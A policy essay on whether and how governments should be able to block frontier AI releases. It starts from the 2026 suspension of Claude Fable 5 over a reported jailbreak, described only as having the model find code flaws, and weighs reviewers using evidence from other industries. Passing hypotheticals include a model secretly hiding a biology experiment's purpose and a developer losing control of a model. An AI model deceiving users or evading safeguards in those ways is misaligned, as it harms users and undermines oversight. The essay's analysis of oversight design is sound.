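Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. Its other models stayed available.

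The Commerce Department issued the order under its power over exports. Export controls can apply inside the country because US law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

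Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Third Way writes that another company had discovered the jailbreak and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The Wall Street Journal traced the directive to talks between Amazon's chief executive and the government.

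Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In a demonstration, the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Before launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private groups and Anthropic's own staff had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

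This account comes from a company that was losing business, and the government has not published its own evidence. Two days later, a senior official gave a different reason, blaming the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities and saying it had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A developer's poor response to a warning can be a good reason to intervene. But outsiders cannot tell whether officials objected mainly to the model's abilities or to the company's conduct, and a developer would need to correct different things in each case.

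Anthropic complied with the order but disputed it. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a frontier model, because every safeguard in use has some weakness of this kind. That conclusion follows if the government applies the rule to every developer. A more workable rule would base recalls on how much harm the jailbreak makes possible beyond what people can already do with other models.

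The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began returning the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic had worked with the government while the controls were in place, but Third Way notes that the administration did not explain its decision or describe any changes that had made the models safe.

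An appeal would have been difficult. The usual basis for such orders, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts them from most of the rules courts ordinarily use to review federal agencies' actions. A company can ask the department to reconsider, or argue in court that an order is unconstitutional or goes beyond what the statute allows. Either would probably have taken longer than the 18 days the controls lasted.

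The order was also poorly matched to the danger. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality reliably, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a Canadian hospital lost access.

The White House then pressed OpenAI, which changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. A request needs no legal basis, and the company has nothing to appeal because it formally agreed. But OpenAI had a strong reason to agree, having seen the government shut down a competitor's best model. Third Way had asked whether officials would have treated GPT-5.5 as harshly as Fable 5, given the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. The pressure on OpenAI shows that Anthropic was not the only target, although changing a model before launch is much less disruptive than withdrawing one from hundreds of millions of users.

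On 4 August, Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its handling of the two companies. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes the standards for judging a model's national security risk as opaque.

### Proposals for a permanent power

Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Several proposals would give the government permanent power over releases, but they differ on who could stop a model and when.

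| Proposal | Review before release | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Act | NSA has access for at least 21 days | None |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Government has access 45 days before release | Not included in the duty to give access |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private auditors examine the developer | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None reported | Homeland Security Department, by emergency order |
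| Senate draft of September 2026 | Still under negotiation | Government, subject to challenge in federal court |
| Third Way's plan | Compulsory safety review | A model that fails cannot go on sale |

Warner's second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department. It would also require developers to share new models with the government before release, according to *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026). Unless the board could also forbid a release, a developer could share its model, wait 45 days and launch against the board's advice. The longer period would still let testers do more and give the developer time to act on what they found.

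On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can defeat. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Because there was no vote, the objection does not show how many senators opposed the bill, and it does not mean that Cruz rejects every power to block a model.

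Cruz was himself negotiating a bill with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published the text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who would run the tests.

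The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. If it overrode the Illinois audits and New York's penalties, the federal government could block releases in rare cases, but developers would perhaps face less scrutiny the rest of the time. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups urged senators in a letter of 16 September to let states go further than federal law. They also wanted the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits.

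Under the FRONTIER Act, a private auditor (IVO) that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. The bill would also require reports of some incidents that harmed nobody, such as unauthorised access to a model's weights or a developer losing control of a model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, concludes that the government would receive a lot of information but could act only on large events. Third Way similarly criticises the bill for never requiring anyone to decide before launch whether a model should go on sale.

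The AI Kill Switch Act is also an emergency measure. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models (Office of Representative Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against systems that might cause catastrophic harm. A bipartisan Senate bill covered by PYMNTS would go further by barring developers from deploying an advanced system until it met criteria set by a new federal office.

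Third Way also wants a review that every frontier model must pass. Either CAISI or licensed IVOs could conduct it, trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get early access, and decisions would be temporary and reversible where possible. This review would be a veto, because a model that failed it would be kept off the market. Third Way denies that it wants to give the government a standing veto, on the grounds that the government already has one. The plan is better understood as an attempt to put that existing power under written rules.

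Third Way compares its plan with the way the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology. The comparison fits medicines and nuclear plants, which need a regulator's approval, but it doesn't fit cars. American manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and the regulator tests some of them later and can force a recall.

In 2024, California considered a different approach in SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing or using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. After an outside audit, the developer would have had to judge for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, and would have been held responsible later for a wrong decision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

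### What the European Union and the courts can order

The EU already has a permanent power to stop a model. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, acting for the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information, and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For the evaluation, it can require access to the model through an API or to its source code.

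If a developer breaks the rules, the Commission can require it to comply. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model from the market or recall it. Before taking such steps, the Commission can open talks with the developer and make binding any commitments the developer offers.

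A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, about 40 times what the Secure AI Act's minimum fines would add up to in a year. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

The AI Office does not approve models before release, so it will usually act after people have begun using a model. Its order would not stop the developer from selling that model outside the EU.

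Courts can also impose limits if asked. Florida's attorney general has asked for them, and Public Citizen and other non-profits have sued five developers in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models.

### Arguments for and against a veto

A veto can prevent harm that no fine or lawsuit could put right afterwards. It also removes the competitive reason to launch early, because developers know their rivals must wait for approval too. But a reviewer will sometimes block a safe model or approve a dangerous one.

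Suppose developers submit 20 models a year and one of them is too dangerous to release. The reviewer blocks 80% of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones. In an average year it blocks 0.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones, so about 70% of the models it blocks are safe. If each safe model blocked costs society $2 billion, the veto is worth having only if a dangerous model would do more than $4.75 billion of damage on average. If waiting for the review also costs $200 million for each model submitted, that threshold rises to $9.75 billion.

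A model that could help someone start a pandemic would easily exceed that figure, while one that gives bad financial advice probably would not. This favours a narrow veto for catastrophic risks. It also means that a reviewer could be wrong in most of its vetoes and still do more good than harm, although this would be hard to explain to the developers it had stopped.

Officials may tend to refuse releases, because the public will blame them if a model they approved causes a disaster but will hardly notice if a useful model never appears. Third Way warns that frontier models appear every few months, whereas agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. Delaying a model that can find software flaws also carries a safety risk, because defenders have to wait for it as well as attackers. Giving trusted defenders early access would reduce that risk, and a deadline would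 limit the delay, though reviewers make more mistakes when rushed.

Reviewers with a veto would probably need deep access, which increases the risk of leaks. The Secure AI Act would require developers to make available the weights of each covered model and the software needed to run it. Anyone who stole these from the government could run the model without the developer's monitoring. Testing on the developer's premises would avoid creating another copy, but the developer could watch the testers work.

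Critics can also object that foreign developers would keep developing and releasing models. An American veto could cover foreign models sold in the United States, as the EU's rules do in Europe, but it could not stop a foreign government from using its own models. If a rival abroad would have a comparable model in six months, blocking an American one gains at most six months. The veto may still be worthwhile, but only if defenders use that time to fix software or prepare for an outbreak.

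A compulsory review could also protect large companies from new competitors. A $5 million review would cost a developer with $10 billion in revenue 0.05% of that revenue, but would cost one with $50 million in revenue 10%. Limiting the review to the most capable models would spare most small companies, and public money could pay for the first review of a newcomer's model. Third Way wants the rules to be light enough not to deter responsible competitors.

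In June 2026 the government stopped Fable 5 without a law giving it a veto over releases. This weakens the common objection that a veto would give politicians too much power over AI companies. A statute could require the government to publish its criteria, give written reasons and face a prompt appeal, and Anthropic had none of these protections. Such a law would not prevent a president from also using export controls unless Congress limited that power too.

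### Use inside the company

A review before public release comes too late to prevent harm that a model does while only the developer's staff are using it. Several of the incidents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened during the companies' own tests. A veto over public release could make this problem worse, because a developer whose model failed the review might keep it for internal research, where nobody outside the company would review it.

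The Secure AI Act would apply when a developer introduces a model into commerce, so a model used only inside the company would apparently not be covered. Even when a model does reach customers, the length of the access period can determine whether the review starts before internal use. Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to wide internal use on 24 February 2026 and gave it to outside partners on 7 April. A 21-day access period before 7 April would have begun on 17 March, three weeks after internal use started, while a 45-day period would have begun on 21 February, three days before internal use.

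Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories want outsiders to examine models before both internal and external deployment. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal law, would demand less of developers. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would require a developer's safety framework to cover decisions about internal use. The developer would have to write down how it makes those decisions, but would still make them alone.

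If a veto also covered internal use, the law would have to define when use begins, since engineers have to run a model to train and test it. The law could date use from when staff outside the testing team gain access to the model, or from when the model can act on the company's main systems. A reviewer would also need to know about models the developer did not plan to sell, and the developer might be the only source of that information.

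### Changes after approval

Approval applies to the model as the reviewer saw it. Afterwards the developer may train it further, connect it to new tools or relax safeguards that annoy customers. Users may also find new jailbreaks. The draft Great American AI Act would require a new transparency report when a developer deploys a model with a "substantial modification", but a series of small changes could add up to a large one.

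Suppose a model succeeds at 10% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the law requires a new review after any update that raises this rate by more than a tenth (to above 11% in this case). The developer makes ten updates, each of which raises the rate by a twentieth. No update triggers a review, but the model now succeeds at about 16% of the tasks. Comparing each version with the last one that a reviewer approved would solve this by requiring a new review at the second update.

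Some changes need no action by the developer. If someone builds better software for running the model as an agent, the model may complete tasks that it failed during the review. Third Way suggests making approval temporary, which would force reviewers to assess the model again. They could do so sooner if the developer had to report serious jailbreaks and misuse as they occurred.

### Downloadable weights

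Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because customers were using it on computers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. A government could forbid companies from using the weights and order websites to remove them, but it could not find every private copy.

Safeguards are also less reliable in an open-weight model. Users can train it further to remove its refusals, and can run it without the filters a developer would place around it. A reviewer therefore has to judge what the model could do without safeguards, including after someone with bad intentions has trained it further.

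A reviewer who refuses to approve an open-weight release can still approve it next year if the evidence improves, but cannot reverse an approval once the weights are published. So when the evidence is equally uncertain, the reviewer has reason to demand more before a developer publishes weights than before it launches a model through an app.

A developer could gather some of that evidence by offering the model through its own service for several months before publishing the weights. Users would expose many of the model's faults while the developer could still withdraw it. Testers would still have to look for dangers that appear only when someone retrains the model, because users would not expose those before the weights were published.

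## Is an industry body or a government agency better placed?

Either an industry body or a government agency could exercise most of these powers if the law allowed it. Nobody has tried both on frontier AI models and compared the results, so the best evidence comes from older industries. Medical devices offer the most direct comparison, because for years many of the same products went through private approval in Europe and government approval in the United States.

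### Medical devices in Europe and the United States

Before selling a high-risk device such as a pacemaker in the European Union, a company needs a certificate from a notified body. This is an organisation, often a private company, that a government has authorised to certify devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. In the US, a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether the device can go on sale. A notified body is more like a licensed private reviewer (IVO) than an industry body, since manufacturers do not run it, but an industry body would also get its money from the companies it judges.

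*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that Europe approved between 2005 and 2010, using public databases to find safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016. Of the 232 devices approved first in Europe, 62 (27%) had an alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 (14%) approved first in the US. After adjusting for treatment type, company size and other differences, alerts and recalls came an estimated 2.9 times as fast for the Europe-first devices. The 95% confidence interval is 1.4 to 6.2, so the difference could be fairly modest or very large.

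The devices were not randomly assigned to Europe or the US. The 232 devices include 103 that the US had not approved at all, and manufacturers with weak evidence may have gone to Europe because they expected an easier review. That would make the Europe-first group riskier from the start, but it would also be a kind of reviewer shopping, so it doesn't excuse the European system. A bigger difficulty is that Europe also required less proof that a device helped patients. The study is therefore good evidence against the European system as a whole, but it cannot separate the effect of private reviewers from the effect of the lower standard.

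European patients also got many devices sooner. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports a median gap between EU and US approval of one month for devices that took an easier US route, and 36 months for new devices that needed the strictest review. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, found gaps of three to seven years in a small sample of heart treatments. Some patients must have benefited from the earlier approvals, and a count of recalls doesn't include that benefit. But Hwang told TCTMD that European doctors often seemed to wait for American trial results before using a device, in which case early approval did little for their patients.

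Outsiders could rarely check the notified bodies' work. Wild and colleagues used Austrian assessments as a substitute because the clinical data behind the European certificates were not available. A 2012 review, *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, describes researchers who asked the manufacturers of 192 devices with safety problems for information such as the name of the approving body and the clinical data, and received it from four manufacturers.

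The best-known failure of this system involved breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified the company and inspected it for years without discovering this. It announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence. By the time French government inspectors found the unapproved silicone in March 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had the implants.

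A government agency that announced its visits might have been fooled too, and the French authorities took years to notice. The scandal is stronger evidence for unannounced inspections than for public reviewers. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or test devices themselves, although they had to act on signs of a problem. A private reviewer can therefore miss a fraud even if it does everything its contract and the law require.

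New EU rules adopted in 2017 require unannounced visits and set stricter standards for both manufacturers and notified bodies, but they kept the private bodies. The EU has postponed full application of the rules from 2024 to 2028, partly over concern about device shortages. The French medical journal Prescrire considers it uncertain whether the reforms have improved device assessment. BioMed (2025), an alliance of European medical societies, warns that manufacturers still cannot count on different notified bodies to reach consistent results for similar devices. Where results differ, a company can gain by choosing its reviewer carefully.

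### Private reviewers under the FDA

The FDA also uses private reviewers, but it doesn't let them decide. Under a voluntary programme that started in 1997, the manufacturer of an eligible device can take its application to an organisation that the FDA has accredited. The programme covers devices that are supposed to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The private reviewer reads the file, asks the manufacturer to fix any gaps and sends the file to the FDA with a recommendation. The FDA can ask for more information, and by law it has 30 days to decide, not counting time spent waiting for answers.

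The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026) covers October 2022 to March 2026. The private reviewers recommended clearance for all 233 device applications that reached an outcome. The FDA cleared 203 and refused nine. The other 21 ended in some other way, usually withdrawal.

The reviewers' perfect record of approvals does not prove that they were lenient, because they had an average of 74 to 102 days with each file, depending on the year, and a manufacturer could use that time to correct weaknesses or give up. The files that reached the FDA should therefore have been better than those that reached the reviewers. The FDA's nine refusals are more informative, because those devices would have gone on sale if the private reviewers had made the final decision. The FDA also made about one request for more information for every four files.

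The programme also attracted few active reviewers. Two of the nine organisations named in the report handled 244 of the 255 applications accepted in the period. Frontier AI has far fewer products to review than medicine, so a market for AI reviewers could be at least as concentrated.

An AI agency that copied this arrangement would still depend on what the private reviewer put in the file. The FDA can usually compare a device with a similar one already on sale, whereas a frontier model may have abilities that no earlier model had. The nine refusals show that a public decision adds something to private review even for relatively familiar products, but we can't infer from them how many faults an agency would find in a file about an unfamiliar one.

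### Boeing's staff and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it, but it delegates part of the work to manufacturers. At Boeing, a unit of company employees performs certification tasks on the agency's behalf. The FAA describes the unit as an independent group within the company.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. MCAS used readings from only one of the plane's two such sensors.

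The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, its management's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture. Democratic staff wrote the report, but they had around 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. They also criticised what they called conflicted representation, in which Boeing employees performed certification tasks for the FAA even though Boeing was the company seeking the certificate (Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*).

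The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, its internal watchdog, found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the process did not ensure that Boeing employees doing delegated certification work were independent enough. FAA engineers in the office overseeing Boeing struggled to balance their own certification work with checking the work of others.

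Delegation alone probably does not explain the failure. An FAA engineer who misunderstood the software could have approved it even if no Boeing employee had acted for the agency. But delegation made the misunderstanding more likely, because the people who knew most about MCAS worked for Boeing and the agency learned about it largely from them. Since everyone had followed the process, a compliance review would have found little wrong. An AI agency that had a veto but read only the developer's documents would be in much the same position as the FAA.

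After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the model's airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished plane is fit to fly and matches the approved design. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing issue them again in alternate weeks, with government inspectors doing the work in the others. AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* reports that the FAA then compared results from Boeing's inspectors and its own over eight months and found them similar. On 20 July 2026 it gave the power back to Boeing in full.

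This is a sensible way to decide how far to trust a private reviewer, but it has two weaknesses as a model for AI. First, Boeing's workers presumably knew whose week it was, so the comparison was a weaker test than an unannounced back-check. Second, inspectors can compare one finished aircraft with the next, but the MCAS failure was a design mistake. Eight months of agreement on production quality would not show whether Boeing's staff could be trusted to judge new software.

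### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Agencies that do the reviews themselves can also give in to pressure. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect large fees from drug companies, and in exchange the agency agreed to review applications faster. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months, and company fees paid for about half of the $680 million it spent on these reviews that year (KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*).

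Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had more safety problems later than other drugs. After the FDA objected that the data contained errors, Carpenter acknowledged and corrected them, added more recent data and found much the same pattern. According to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*, 15% of the 88 drugs approved close to the deadline between 1993 and 2005 later received the FDA's most serious type of warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs.

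These percentages represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so reclassifying a few cases would change them noticeably. The drugs approved late in the process may also have been harder to judge, and hard cases tend to take longer and cause more problems afterwards. But after the deadlines were introduced, approvals clustered in the weeks before them, which suggests that the timetable affected the decisions. The study is moderate evidence that an agency under time pressure misses more dangers.

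Several AI proposals would give reviewers about 30 days. A law could reduce the risk of hurried approvals by letting reviewers extend the deadline once, with published reasons, when a result is unclear. An agency that gets half its review budget from fees paid by the companies it judges is also not fully independent of them, although no single company can withdraw its share because it dislikes a decision.

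### Nuclear operators that police one another

Nuclear power provides the best example of an industry body that inspects its members strictly. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses reactors. Membership is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs.

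Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, called INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in an interview for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). INPO's teams include staff from other plants, who know how to run a reactor. According to a presentation published by the think tank CSIS, when a member falls short, INPO can take the matter to the company's board and press for a change of management, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown. Its ratings also affect a plant's insurance. Its reports are confidential.

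Operators had good reasons to accept this. An accident at one plant could turn the public and politicians against all of them. They also shared an insurance scheme for their reactors. The blogger Devanney argues that this made plants the effective insurers of one another, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get cover. Good inspections also recovered some of their cost. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. A 1998 MIT study linked INPO's work to fewer unplanned shutdowns.

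It is hard to say how much of the industry's better safety record is due to INPO, since the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and plants gained experience. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, INPO's members committed themselves to its standards, while the NRC kept the legal duty to check that each plant obeys the law. Ellis, a former head of INPO, described self-regulation as "not perfect and not sufficient". After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the co-chairman of the US government's inquiry considered a similar body for offshore drilling, but only in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal (2010)).

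AI developers share some of the nuclear operators' motives. A catastrophe caused by one company's model could bring harsh rules for all of them, and one developer's disclosure has already led another to search its own records for similar incidents. But a developer that delays a launch might permanently lose customers to a rival, a risk that American utilities didn't face when they shut a plant for repairs, because they mostly served their own regions. AI developers also have no common insurance pool, and a safer model doesn't necessarily earn more money the way a reactor with fewer shutdowns does.

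Even INPO has trouble recruiting new companies. Of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers when Camacho wrote in April. Some of the others said it was too early to commit or that they might join later. The newcomers have not yet seen the benefits that INPO brought to older plants, and many still have designs only on paper. A voluntary body for AI could likewise recruit the established developers but fail to recruit a new one that has less to lose.

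A successful industry body can also lead the government to reduce its own oversight. Camacho reports that the NRC plans to cut back its inspections, and that Nieh has justified many of the agency's plans by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If the threat of government inspection helps keep INPO strict, these cuts could weaken INPO's oversight as well as the NRC's.

### The same tests applied to AI

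In the four industries, neither type of reviewer is better on every count. The table compares an industry body that has a legal mandate, as in the 2026 proposals for a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), with a government agency that reviews models itself.

| Test | Better placed | Strength of the evidence | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill and pay | Industry body | Moderate | A law that lets the agency pay market salaries |
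| Speed | Industry body | Weak | Enough agency staff to meet a deadline |
| Access to secret information | Agency | Strong for weapons and intelligence | Security clearances for the industry body's staff |
| Freedom from developers | Agency | Moderate | A board and budget that developers cannot influence |
| Freedom from politicians | Industry body | Weak to moderate | A supervising agency that the president controls |
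| Legal power | Agency | Strong | A statute that delegates powers to the industry body |
| Openness to the public | Agency | Weak | Permission for the agency to keep its findings secret |

The best evidence on reviewers' technical skill comes from nuclear power and aviation. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a US industry body, could inspect reactors closely because it employed people who had run them. The Federal Aviation Administration misunderstood MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, because too much of the knowledge was at Boeing. Government pay makes this lack of expertise worse in AI, but governments can choose to pay more, as the better-funded British AI Security Institute shows.

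Europe's private bodies often approved products years before the FDA did, partly because they asked for less evidence. Within the FDA's own programme, private reviewers held files longer on average than the agency did, although that time includes the manufacturer's corrections. An industry body could probably change its tests faster than an agency that must follow public rule-making procedures. An agency can also act quickly in an emergency, as when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch.

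An agency has a clear advantage with classified information, which some weapons tests require. An industry body could employ some people with clearances, but the government would decide who got them and what they could see. Developers may also prefer to show trade secrets to officials rather than to a body that borrows staff from their rivals, though a private body could bar those staff from seeing a competitor's files.

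A government agency depends less on developers for money than an industry body does, but it can still rely on them for knowledge and want them to succeed. Hwang and colleagues found more safety problems with devices that went through Europe's system first, and bond raters became more generous once issuers paid them. These findings apply only partly to an SRO, because a company could not replace it with a more lenient competitor. The NASD is a closer precedent, and its own members discouraged it from investigating them. But the House committee found that Boeing had captured a public agency.

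The best argument for an industry body at present is its independence from politicians. The White House has removed the head of the American testing centre, stopped its public reports and moved to bring its senior officials under presidential advisers. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator that the White House controls. The evidence that an industry body would do better is thinner. A president who controls the agency supervising the body can use it to put pressure on the body, and can also make informal bargains with developers without involving any agency.

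The agency's clearest advantage is legal power. INPO can press its members hard, but it cannot make a start-up join. Congress can delegate powers to a private body, as it has to FINRA, but the courts require a public agency to supervise how the body uses them. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the September 2026 accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...* (2026) draws on finance to argue that self-regulatory organisations can play a limited role but cannot replace public oversight.

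A government agency can be more open than an industry body, but it is not always. The FDA publishes enough about its private reviewers for anyone to count their recommendations and the agency's refusals, while INPO's reports are confidential and European certificates long relied on data that outsiders could not see. But the American AI centre has published no assessments since June 2026, and METR, a private non-profit, has told the public more about frontier models in that time. A legal duty to publish would probably matter more than whether the reviewer was public or private.

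The agency does better on four rows of the table and the industry body on three, but the tests are not equally important for every task. Skill and speed matter most for examining a model, while legal power and freedom from developers matter most for deciding whether the developer can release it. This is the main argument for giving the two tasks to different organisations.

### Dividing the work

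In a divided arrangement, an industry body or private reviewer tests the model, an agency decides whether it can be released, and a third organisation checks a sample of the tests. The FDA's programme already separates testing from the decision. A reviewer that depends on the developer can still write a lenient report, but it cannot approve the product by itself. The agency can decide on far more products than its own staff could examine from scratch.

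The value of the agency's second opinion depends on its access to the tester's records and staff. Suppose the tester wrongly passes 20% of dangerous models. If the agency has the full test records, can question the staff and catches half of these mistakes, 10% of dangerous models get through. If it reads only the tester's summary and catches one mistake in ten, 18% get through. The agency therefore needs a right to the underlying records and enough experts to examine them, including a few who could run a test themselves.

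The second stage also blocks more safe models. If the tester wrongly rejects 10% of them and the agency wrongly rejects 10% of the rest, 19% of safe models fail. Letting developers appeal to the agency against the tester's rejection would reduce that share. But it would also give them a second chance to get a dangerous model approved, so the agency should publish its reasons whenever it overrules a tester who found a serious risk.

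Each stage takes time. In the year to September 2025, applications in the FDA's programme took an average of 141 days from when the private reviewer received the file to the final decision. An AI developer would be unlikely to accept that delay for a model it expected to replace within months. The agency could save time by following the tests as they happened instead of waiting for the report. But its officials should not help design the tests, because they would later be judging their own work.

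Another risk is that the tester is careless or dishonest and the agency cannot tell from the file. A third organisation can guard against this by repeating a sample of the tests. The Gujarat experiment suggests that such checks work best when the company neither chooses nor pays the tester. In AI, the checker could repeat the tests with results closest to a danger threshold, as well as a few chosen at random. The random ones matter because a tester who knew which results would be checked could be careless with the others.

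Sampling costs less than a full second review. If a full set of tests cost $2 million, repeating a quarter of them would cost about $500,000, which is small compared with a frontier developer's revenue. Finding people is harder, because the checker needs experts who took no part in the first review and have no ties to the developer, and there are few of them. The checker also needs access to the unreleased model, which adds to the security risk.

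The work could also be divided by type of risk. The agency could test for help with weapons, where it has secret knowledge, and leave honesty, sabotage and the automation of research to private specialists. This would keep classified material inside the government, but each side might leave a danger that involved both areas to the other. For example, a model might design a harmless-looking biology experiment for a user while hiding its purpose, which would concern both the weapons testers and the specialists in deception. One organisation would therefore have to remain responsible for the whole assessment.

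The power to write standards can also be separated from the power to apply them. An industry body that both sets a danger threshold and tests models against it can relax the threshold when too many members' models fail. If the body could only propose a threshold, and an agency had to approve any change in public, it would be harder to weaken the standard quietly. Requiring approval would also delay useful changes, such as replacing a test that every new model passes, so the agency could let the body tighten a standard immediately and require advance approval only for relaxing one.

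Dividing the work can weaken responsibility. BAE Systems, QinetiQ and the ministry all had a part in the Nimrod safety case, and each failed to catch what the others had missed. A tester may be less careful if it expects the agency to find its mistakes, while the agency may assume that the tester has already found the developer's. The developer, the tester and the agency could each sign a short statement of what they had checked themselves and what they had taken on trust. Readers could then see whether anyone had tested a safeguard on which the decision depended.

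The law would also have to specify what happens when a sample check contradicts the original test. The agency could suspend a model that runs on the developer's own computers while the two teams look for the reason. Suspension would achieve little once people had downloaded a model's weights, so the check on an open-weight model would have to come before its release.
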